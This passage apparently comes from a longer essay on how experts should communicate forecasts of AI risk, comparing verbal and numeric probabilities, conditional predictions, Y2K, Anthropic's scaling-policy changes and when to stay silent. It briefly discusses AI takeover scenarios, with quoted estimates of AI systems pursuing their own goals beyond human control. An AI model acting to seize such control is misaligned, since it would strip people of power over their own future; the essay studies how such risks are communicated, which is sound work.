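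The dates differ much more in the risk they pose to the speaker's reputation. Someone who announced in March 2024 that AI would take over most jobs in 2026 would have a failed prediction to explain by now. Someone who said 2060 has another 34 years before that date arrives. If the near date didn't make people more concerned in the meantime, the speaker was worse off for choosing it.

The survey's forecasts were about jobs, and a near date might work differently for a threat to people's lives. Everyone in the survey was shown the forecast, but in ordinary life a warning first has to get noticed, and a near date can help with that, as it did in the title of *AI 2027*. A speaker who really expects something next year should say so, whether or not the date sways people, because those who do listen need to know how long they have.

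### Two warnings from the autumn of 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die".

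The wording changed as other people reported it. Wells's subtitle is "AI will probably kill most of us", which changes "many" to "most" and leaves out the condition that a takeover happens first. The headline of Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, includes the phrase "three-year alarm bell" but doesn't indicate how likely the event is.

"High risk" is also vague. Teigen mentions a proposed scale for medical risks on which anything above 1% counts as high. But students and doctors who were asked what "high risk" meant said about 40% to 50%.

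Christiano seems to have meant something like the second. In an interview a week after the first lecture, he put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the chance within three years at close to 50% if AI labs fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). If both figures rest on the same assumptions, he must expect the risk to grow quickly. After a 10% risk in the first year, the risk in each of the next two would have to be about 25% for the three-year risk to reach 50%.

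The interviewer's summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives a third figure, a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is a claim about capability, and it could come true without any takeover. A reader who confuses it with the 10% will think Christiano is more than three times as pessimistic about the coming year as he is.

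In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News kept "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026) dropped it in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, though the article's summary says that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that his figure assumed a lack of proper safeguards.

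Taken literally, "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. Teigen explains that listeners expect a value close to the one they hear, because they assume that someone who had 40% in mind would have said "more than 40%". Maxwell's "10%" is therefore probably what most readers took from the original. The open end still makes the claim hard to score. If humanity is alive in September 2036, Hubinger's Brier score is 0.01 if he meant 10% and 0.16 if he meant 40%. "10 to 20%" would have been just as short and much clearer, if that is what he believed.

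### One warning in three formats

Christiano's three-year warning is a good one to rewrite because he has given it in both words and numbers. Suppose his condition holds because the labs do not take the steps he wants, and no takeover has happened by November 2029. The last column uses the listener from the earlier Bayes example, who starts with 50% trust and otherwise thinks a takeover has a 1% chance.

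| Format | Wording | Brier score if nothing happens | Trust falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "There is a high risk of an AI takeover by November 2029" | None | Depends on what "high" meant |
| One number | "There is a 50% chance of an AI takeover by November 2029" | 0.25 | 34% |
| Probability range | "There is a 40 to 60% chance of an AI takeover by November 2029" | 0.16 to 0.36 | 38% to 29% |

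The version in words would leave Christiano and his critics arguing about what he had said. He could truthfully reply that a high risk is not a certainty, but his critics would also be right that everyone had understood him to be predicting a takeover, and they could cite Wells's subtitle as evidence. "High risk" points firmly towards the event, so on the directionality account it should look wrong when the event doesn't happen.

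He has a better answer if he said "50%", because he gave the same chance to no takeover happening. He would still lose a fair amount of trust, and he should, since a listener who thought the chance was 1% would have done better. He would lose about as much with the range. The range is more honest if he is unsure whether the figure is 40% or 60%, but a hostile writer could shorten it to "up to 60%".

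The experiments suggest that ordinary listeners might not treat the three versions very differently. In the closest case, an adviser said that a stock was "likely" to rise, or had a 70% or 75% chance of rising, and it then fell. The adviser fared equally badly with the word and the number. Nobody tested 50%, and the stock experiments did not include ranges. A number at this level mainly helps the smaller group of people who keep records and want to know whether Christiano is well calibrated.

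An outcome range suits events that the speaker is nearly sure will happen at some point, so it would be a poor choice here. "Between 2027 and 2029" sounds as if a takeover is certain and only the year is in doubt, but Christiano thinks there may well be no takeover by then.

Speakers can also state both sides of the probability. Teigen suggests that people who want to sound balanced may have to alternate between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Hubinger could have written that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, and so an 80 to 90% chance that it would not. This wording is less alarming, though a journalist might still print only the first half. In 2036, he could point out that he had said humanity would probably survive.

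### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think that nobody should put numbers on such events. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The usual way to check a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, but this can't confirm a forecast of human extinction because nobody would be alive to check it.

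Harford also doubts that a good estimate would help much. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the planners had not considered whether that demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, people can trade estimates of the probability of doom for years without discussing how AI might cause harm or what to do about it.

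The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) has a more political objection. In *The Doom Franchise*, he argues that charts, numbers and simulations give prophecies of doom an "illusory objectivity", and compares them with 1970s computer models that warned of overpopulation and collapse. He draws on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, who calls such calculations "technologies of hubris". She worries that once experts have turned a decision into a technical question, people without the right expertise lose their say in it, even if it affects their lives.

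Harford and Recht are right that "10%" can sound like a measurement when it is one person's judgement. But someone who says "high risk" also has a rough probability in mind, and listeners may take it to be anything from just over 1% to 50%. Anyone deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile needs to know which probability the speaker means. A speaker worried about false precision can use a round number or a range and say where it came from. In the experiments, using a range did the speaker very little harm.

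Numbers also make it easier to see when two forecasts conflict. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. The systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Hubinger puts the chance that it kills everyone by 2036 at more than 10%. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the two estimates cannot both be right. If Hubinger had said "a serious risk" and the project had said "unlikely", readers might have thought that they roughly agreed.

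The project also partly addresses the deadline problem by making forecasts about smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people could survive and count. This is similar in spirit to Grace's proposal to score many predictions. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from these forecasts.

None of this fully answers Recht, because a probability can't settle how much money, growth or freedom people should give up to make a disaster less likely. AI experts have no special authority on that question. Two people can accept Hubinger's 10% and still disagree about whether companies should stop building more powerful systems.

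## Choosing a conditional prediction

Christiano's 50% chance of an AI takeover applies only if AI labs fail to take proactive steps, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" assumed a lack of proper safeguards. Conditional predictions like these can be more useful as warnings because people can see what they could change, but the speaker can also use the condition as an excuse if nothing happens.

### Three common conditions

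| Claim | What would show it wrong | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|
| "If progress continues at this rate, X will happen by 2029" | Progress keeps up the pace, and X does not happen by then | Nobody learns whether the claim was right |
| "If no one slows development, X will happen by 2029" | Nobody slows down, and X does not happen by then | Nobody learns whether the claim was right |
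| "If a model passes this test, it needs this safeguard" | Models that pass the test do no harm for years without the safeguard | The claim waits for a later model |

A prediction that depends on the rate of progress needs to give that rate as a number and name a consequence that the trend doesn't already guarantee. "If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be eight times as long in a year" cannot fail, because it is only arithmetic. It becomes a prediction if the speaker adds that companies will then lay off half their programmers. Unless the speaker has also said how much slowing is allowed, both sides can claim to be right if the doubling time turns out to be four and a half months.

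Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, defines "double the rate of progress" fairly exactly, as two years' worth of progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain.

The condition "if no one slows development" is harder to check, because someone is usually slowing some part of it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company can pause releases and still train a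 more capable model, and a proposal doesn't slow anyone down by itself. Forecasters who rely on this condition, as the *AI 2027* team now does, should say what would count as slowing, such as a leading company halting the training of new models for at least three months.

Claims about tests and safeguards are the hardest to grade. If a company adds a safeguard and no harm follows, people who thought it necessary and those who thought it pointless can both feel vindicated. A test may also be a poor guide to the danger. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

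### What a conditional adds to the overall forecast

The invented researcher from the power-grid example gives a 30% chance of an accident by the end of 2028. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that grid operators hand control to AI systems during 2027, and a 60% chance of an accident by the end of 2028 if they do. A handover followed by an accident then contributes:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18%

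The other 12 percentage points come from futures in which the operators keep control but something else goes wrong, such as hackers using AI to attack the grid. There is a 70% chance that the operators keep control, so the chance of an accident if they do must be about 17%.

Someone who hears only the 60% cannot work out the overall chance of an accident. It would be 18% if an accident were impossible without a handover, and 60% if an accident were equally likely with or without one. The researcher therefore needs to give the overall chance as well.

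A headline writer might turn her claim into "60% chance of grid disaster by 2028", which is twice what she believes. An EconoTimes headline similarly put Christiano's three-year odds "near 50%" and left the condition for the article. Conditions are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. She could protect herself by putting the overall figure first, so that the claim is still true if a journalist cuts the second half: "There is a 30% chance of an accident by the end of 2028, rising to 60% if operators hand control to AI."

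The condition also affects how much trust she should lose if no accident happens. The table uses the listener from the earlier Bayes example, who starts with 50% trust.

| What the listener heard | What happened by the end of 2028 | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "60% if operators hand over control" | No handover, no accident | 50% |
| "60% if operators hand over control" | Handover, no accident | 29% |
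| "60%" | No accident, with or without a handover | 29% |
| "30%" | No accident | 41% |

By her own numbers, if no accident happens, there is an 83% chance that the operators never handed over control. Her conditional prediction would then be untested, and a listener who remembered it should trust her as much as before, though anyone who remembered only the headline would think she had been badly wrong.

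Real audiences may not make this distinction. The experiments on volcanoes, floods, stocks and salted roads don't show whether they do, because none used a conditional forecast. Researchers could adapt the stock experiment by having the adviser say that a stock will probably rise if the central bank cuts interest rates. The stock would then fall, and half the participants would learn that the bank had cut rates, while the other half would learn that it had not. If both halves blamed the adviser equally, that would mean a condition gives a speaker little protection.

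A forecaster also builds a track record more slowly with conditional predictions, because a grader can score them only when the condition holds. If each condition has a 30% chance of holding, the forecaster needs about 33 predictions to get ten scores.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a good warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it in time.

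But a speaker can also say this about a warning that was never sound. The best way to check is to see what happened to people who ignored the warning. The year 2000 (Y2K) computer bug allows a rough version of this check.

### The year 2000 bug

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers often stored years as two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. Quiggin's *Y2K* describes how the warnings changed. At first people feared that chips inside aircraft, lifts and other machines would fail and bring technological society to a halt. Later, most people thought that large organisations in English-speaking countries had fixed their systems in time, but expected dire results elsewhere. Governments told travellers to avoid countries like Italy and Russia. According to Nextgov (1999), some members of the US Congress had singled out China, Russia and Italy. Russia's defence ministry was skipping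 the line-by-line checks because it lacked time, according to a Pentagon message.

The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparations at about $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives a figure of nearly £400 billion, roughly twice as much.

The Y2K bug caused only minor problems on January 1, 2000, even in countries that had done little to prepare, such as Russia and South Korea. Robin Lee, a Harvard student, wrote that Italy had spent far less than the United States and "did just fine", and quoted an Italian headline that began "The Bug Was a Dud".

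People still disagree about whether Y2K was a false alarm, partly because they are judging different conditional claims:

- "If a country does few repairs, it will suffer serious disruption." Several countries roughly met this condition and had no serious disruption, so this was a false alarm.
- "If large organisations don't repair their most important systems, some of those systems will fail." Most large organisations in the countries that worried about the bug did repair them, so this claim is largely untested. There is some evidence for it, though. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's article had found faults that would have affected a company that ran medical tests for millions of patients in Queensland.

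The CFO defends the spending by arguing that the countries that did little were less computerised, so they had less to go wrong, and were more used to coping. This argument is more convincing for Russia than for Italy. Some defenders also say that repairing the big systems protected everyone else, like herd immunity. That is plausible where companies shared software, because one supplier's repair could reach customers who had done nothing. But it would mean that the people who predicted chaos in Italy had misunderstood the problem.

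Many systems were never in danger from the Y2K bug. CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* quotes Greg Hanson, who led the US Air Force's $345 million Y2K programme, as saying that many embedded chips did not use calendar dates.

Evidence was also available before the deadline. The research firm Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would happen before 2000. If ten serious failures were coming and each had an independent 30% chance of happening before 2000, the chance that none would was only 3%. Quiggin and other sceptics saw no serious incidents during 1999, and predicted that even unprepared countries would be fine. Anyone who gives a conditional warning about AI could similarly help listeners by naming the smaller accidents that should come first.

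Quiggin blames the lasting disagreement on the near absence of serious peer-reviewed work on the size of the problem or the costs and benefits of different responses. A five-page Australian Senate report called the country's $12 billion well spent. A 30-page American report also called the repairs a success, but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix problems as they appeared. Quiggin is defending his own prediction, but he also explains why others see it differently. Programmers in large organisations remember finding and fixing real faults, while people in small businesses and schools mostly remember an extra worry.

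### Promises with a condition

AI companies also use conditionals to make promises about their own behaviour. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a company must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. In the main example, X is the ability to give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and using a weapon of mass destruction. People who expect this capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can both accept the commitment, because it requires little of the company until a model gets close to having the capability.

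Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The promise had some effect in May 2025, when the company activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low.

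In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that if one company paused without clear evidence of danger, most people would probably think it was crying wolf.

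The old policy already had an escape clause, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces to a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards had passed a danger threshold or was about to. Many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

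Some people trusted the company less after the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it had broken promises people relied on, and that its commitments were now only statements of intent. But he thought announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, but became more positive, partly because the new policy requires regular public reports on risk. None of these writers measured trust, and they follow such policies much more closely than most people do.

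The old rules may also have discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The declaration fits the idea that companies are more willing to admit reaching a threshold when doing so has less serious consequences for them. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July.

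A company can rebuild some trust by keeping simpler promises. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming, by January 1, 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on October 6, after about 70% of the planned time. The promise had a date and a test, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had passed.

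Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if the company ever makes an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The pause that Anthropic announced on November 30 might eventually qualify, but it was less than a week old on December 5, and it applies to general release, not to training.

### Telling an honest condition from an escape clause

An honest condition tells listeners when the speaker will have to admit an error. Listeners can ask three questions about it.

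1. Did the speaker state it beforehand? After Anthropic changed its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for credit for having called the old one empty. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post searched for a written prediction and found none, though another remembered him making such predictions in front of 30 or more people in 2024. Critics can also invent conditions too late. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the danger signs that people might have chosen in 2020, and argues that companies should pause because AI has since shown them or nearly shown them. That may be a good reason for caution, but it can't prove that anyone broke a promise.
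2. Can other people observe whether it held? *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argues that companies must define risk thresholds so that others can show when a commitment has failed and nobody can move the goalposts.
3. Is it outside the speaker's control? A company can choose whether to keep a promise, but it should not also be able to choose whether the promise applies.

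| Condition | Stated beforehand | Observable | Outside the speaker's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher: operators hand control of the grid to AI | Yes | Yes, if she defines "control" | Yes |
| Y2K: a country does few repairs | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Amodei, 2023: progress continues and people add no safeguards | Yes | Partly | Partly, because his company can add them |
| Anthropic's old exit: a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Yes | Partly | Partly, because Anthropic judges the rival |
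| Anthropic's current policy: it has a clear lead over competitors | Yes | Hard for outsiders to check | Partly, because its own progress affects the lead |
| Christiano: labs fail to take proactive steps | Yes | Only with a list of steps | Mostly |

A clear lead is one of the few situations in which Anthropic, under its current policy, promises to delay a very powerful model until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether such a situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

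Even what its supporters call an "escape clause" can be fairly honest. Karnofsky quotes METR's original 2023 suggestion, under which a company that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Outsiders could then hold the company to account, and it would have a strong reason not to use the clause lightly.

Christiano's condition would also be easy to improve. He could name two or three steps that labs should take and a date for each. Since he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he should also ask someone with no ties to any AI company to judge whether the labs have taken those steps.

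## Choosing to say nothing

Some people who think AI is very dangerous refuse to give any date for the danger, even a conditional one. They give three reasons, each partly true: a date adds little to the case that AI is dangerous, critics will hold a missed date against the whole case, and a miss will damage other people's reputations too.

### Whether a date adds anything

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. She would ask for a pause whether she expected the danger in 2028 or 2035, so most new forecasts would not change what she does. She accepts that a good estimate can help with outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example.

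The survey in which near dates hardly raised concern about jobs also suggests that a date adds little. But timing matters a lot to people who don't yet see anything to prepare for. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes an old debate in which one side said AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, so people should prepare, and the other said it wouldn't, so preparing would be a waste of time. She thinks both positions made sense. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* says that in early 2025 someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". Those physicists did not share the belief that Elmore's argument starts from.

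Dates also matter to a student considering a five-year doctorate or a foundation deciding how fast to spend its money. Both need to know whether to plan for five years or thirty, but they can usually ignore a revision from 2029 to 2031.

### Who pays for a missed date

Critics do hold the dates people once predicted against their new warnings. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and that this record at least cancels out the reasons to give his current estimates extra weight. But the reputational loss isn't always large, since Musk, Zitron and Kokotajlo all kept their audiences after missing or moving a predicted date.

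The shared cost worries a commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. If today's language models don't become the superintelligence that Yudkowsky warns about, the commenter thinks the whole movement could justifiably lose a lot of credibility, even though the real danger might arrive five to fifteen years later. The commenter's solution is the opposite of silence, though. Someone prominent should say publicly that superintelligence would be deadly and is probably a long way off, so that at least one person still has credibility afterwards. (The commenter isn't sure that credibility works this way.)

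### The argument over a title

Yudkowsky (2025) posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* in December on the discussion forum LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accused the funder Open Philanthropy of promoting dates for advanced AI that were much too late, and asked its staff to correct him if he was wrong. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median date of about 2050 for "transformative AI". He told LessWrong readers that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff".

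One of them replied that people can also be wrong by expecting AI too soon, and mentioned *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky answered that he had shaken his head at that title because it meant "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He had long been telling people to stop swapping AGI dates "as if they were astrological signs".

Yudkowsky had not complained to the team about the title at the time because he expected complaining to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, before it had a title, and would probably have chosen a different one if he had objected before the launch. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have made a mistake.

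Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Yudkowsky more directly. He thinks people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others treat it as urgent and the speakers can "stand corrected" if it doesn't happen. Another participant thought the exact year hardly mattered, because if AI still looks like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have protected its authors' reputations.

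### The date a silent person implies

The reader who brought up *AI 2027* also argued that Yudkowsky had not really kept quiet about dates:

- In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030.
- In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten, which would be in about September 2028.
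- He attacked forecasts of 2050 fiercely but hardly ever challenged very early ones.

The reader inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from all this, and thought this implied forecast would look worse than Cotra's explicit one if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037.

The bet and the tweet are fairly weak evidence. Another participant called such predictions "joking", and the tweet was meant to cool the excitement about ChatGPT. The third point is stronger, because a person who corrects errors in only one direction shows which way he leans. But it shows only a direction, so anyone grading Yudkowsky has to make up a date for him, and he can always say it is the wrong one. Staying neutral about dates requires challenging early ones as readily as late ones.

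Yudkowsky also thinks a published number can do harm. He imagines shouting for passengers on a sinking ship to get to the lifeboats while a man in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. By the cost-loss rule, a 10% chance of sinking is a very good reason to get into a lifeboat. The man's mistake is to let people think 10% is low, which he could fix by telling them what to do about the risk.

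### An experiment on holding back advice

*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) tested whether advisers keep their influence by holding back. The experiment divided 690 people into groups of five investors and one adviser. In each round, every investor could keep 7 tokens or invest. Investing paid one token for each person who invested, plus the quality of the project, a random whole number from 0 to 5. Even if all five invested, they profited only when the quality was 3 or more. In the basic version, only the adviser got a clue to the quality, and the clue was right 80% of the time. The adviser could say only "Invest" or "Don't Invest".

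The adviser had a motive to say "Invest" too often. At any quality above 0, the adviser earned 10 tokens if everyone invested and 2 if anyone did not. At a quality of 1, full investment therefore earned the adviser 10 tokens but left each investor with 6 instead of 7.

Most advisers resisted at least some of the time. Over 20 rounds, only 12 of the 84 advisers in the main versions consistently recommended investing whenever their clue was 1 or more. Another 24 waited for a clue of at least 2, and 20 waited for at least 3. The rest followed no consistent rule. In groups that had been reluctant to invest before they had an adviser, those who waited for a 2 earned the most, and were more than twice as likely as the other types to earn above the median. So a little restraint paid, but more restraint did not. (The advisers chose their own rules, so other differences between them might explain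 some of this.)

After bad advice, fewer people invested the next two times the adviser recommended it. By the third time, the effect had almost halved and could have been chance. The advisers then moved to new groups, which could see their records:

| Times the adviser had recommended a project of quality 0 or 1 | Number of advisers | Average number of investors, out of 5, when the adviser told the new group to invest |
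|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 27 | 3.83 |
| 2 or more | 30 | 2.92 |

Advisers lost influence through bad luck as well as greed. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at bad advice that came from false clues. Letting advisers report their clue, or showing it to investors after each round, had no significant effect on anyone's earnings. Making the clues right 90% of the time did help, partly because investors became more willing to follow the advice.

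This experiment supports setting a threshold before calling on people to act, as Roulston and Smith recommended. It only weakly supports silence, because the cautious advisers still gave advice in every round and "Don't Invest" was useful information. Investors also learned the truth at the end of each round, so an adviser could recover from a mistake within minutes, whereas someone who names a year for AGI may have to wait a decade.

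### An experiment on hiding evidence

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, studied people who were paid to look well informed. A "reporter" saw the outer colour of a ball, blue or orange, and had to help predict the colour of its hidden core. Half the time the ball came from a reliable urn, in which the two colours always matched. Otherwise it came from an urn in which the outer colour did not help predict the core's colour. The reporter announced a colour without knowing which urn the ball came from. An evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the reliable urn, and the reporter's pay rose with that estimate. Reporters who saw blue had to say so, but those who saw orange could claim to have seen blue.

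In one version, 60% of the cores were blue. A reporter who saw orange could infer a 67% chance that the core was orange, so honesty was the best way to look informed to a trusting evaluator. In the other version, 80% of the cores were blue, and seeing orange raised the chance of an orange core from 20% to 43%. That information was valuable, but blue was still more likely, so a reporter who wanted to look informed did better to hide it.

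Reporters were more honest in the version where honesty could benefit them, but even there they often hid orange. Evaluators did not work out how reporters were behaving. In the version where reporters hid orange more often, evaluators reacted more strongly to whether a report was accurate. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that always believed the reporter, reporters learned to be honest in the 60% version.

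Researchers with evidence that a danger is closer than most people think are in a similar position to a reporter who sees orange in the 80% version. If they worry about their reputations, they may repeat the usual view or keep quiet, and the public never hears the evidence that should have doubled its estimate. The reporters had this problem partly because they could name only one colour. Outside the laboratory, a speaker can say "43%" and so admit that the usual view is still more likely to be right.

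### What silence costs

A person who never makes predictions has no record to point to later. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticizes people who boast of one anyway. Cotra's report shows the advantage of having a record. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as before, so in 2025 the forecaster Matthew Barnett could reply to Yudkowsky that 2050 was still a reasonable median for its arrival.

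The invented researcher from the power-grid example can estimate how much trust she would forgo by saying nothing. If she gives a 30% chance of an accident by the end of 2028, the listener from the earlier Bayes example will trust her 41% if nothing happens and 97% if it does. Using her own 30% estimate, her expected trust is 58% if she speaks and 50% if she stays silent. She will probably lose a little trust by speaking, but she has a smaller chance of gaining a lot. This assumes that the audience gives credit for successes as well as blame for failures, and that her 30% is about right.

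Silence also leaves people unprepared if the accident comes early. The backup system in the earlier example costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in an accident. If the chance of an accident is 30%, buying the system saves $14 billion on average, after subtracting its price. If her warning makes the operators one percentage point more likely to buy it, the warning is worth $140 million.

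If careful people keep quiet, the public hears mostly from people who worry less about being wrong. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their forecasts of AGI. The eight median dates, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. If only the boldest of them had spoken publicly, people would have heard just the 2024 forecast, and critics would now be citing it as another failure.

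Open Philanthropy seems to have had this problem with a late predicted date for AI. The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Yudkowsky that people around the funder had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Most of them had not made their forecasts public, so Yudkowsky treated Cotra's published forecast as the view of the whole organisation.

### When to warn without a date

Complete silence makes sense for people who have only public information. Repeating someone else's predicted date adds no evidence, and it increases the shared reputational damage if the prediction fails. People who have private information can usually disclose part of it.

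A warning without a date suits a speaker who understands how something could go wrong but not when, or who wants the same precaution whatever the date. Elmore's call for a pause is an example. The researcher could say that grid operators should not hand control to AI systems until they have tested a backup, and this would be good advice in 2027 or 2040.

The disadvantage is that events can hardly ever contradict such a warning. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that offering specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. As with a conditional warning, it helps to name the smaller failures that should come first. If people ask the researcher when the accident will happen, she should give a wide range, because otherwise they will probably guess a date for her.

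### When to tell officials in private

A private warning is better when only a few people can act on it and publicity would make the danger worse. If a researcher finds a flaw that attackers could use to shut down the grid, she should tell the operators and the government before anyone else.

Publicizing dates can also be risky. A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take early dates for AI seriously, but feared that saying so openly would persuade others that it was important to get involved in AI, but not that AI was dangerous.

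That fear was reasonable, but private forecasts also escape criticism. Yudkowsky wrote his post partly because he felt guilty about having criticised Open Philanthropy in private, where nobody could correct him. Officials who hear a forecast in private also lack outside criticism of it, and may struggle to justify spending public money on a warning they can't discuss. The researcher should therefore put her private warning in writing, with a date and a probability, and let the officials show it to other experts. She also should not tell the public anything that contradicts it, because a leak would do her far more damage than a forecast that missed its date.

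### When to register a forecast for later

Ord's colleagues recorded their forecasts in 2017, and he published the medians in December 2025. Keeping the forecasts private spared them eight years of arguments about dates and still gave them a record they can cite now. This approach suits people who want to build a track record when nobody needs their forecast yet, or when announcing it might change the outcome. It is useless as a warning, because nobody can act on a forecast they haven't seen.

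A sealed forecast is also easy to abuse. Ord released the numbers during an argument about whether Oxford researchers had expected AI too late, and said they had held up well. He may well be right, but people are more likely to reveal an old forecast when it makes them look good. Someone could also seal ten forecasts with ten different years and later reveal only the correct one.

The researcher can prevent both problems by saying in advance how many forecasts she has sealed and when she will release them all. She could leave them with someone independent, or publish a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from her text. The hash does not reveal the forecast, but it lets anyone check later that she has not changed it. (She should add some random characters to the text first, since otherwise anyone could test every likely year until one matched.)

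She should not seal her forecast of the grid accident, though, because the operators need time to build the backup.
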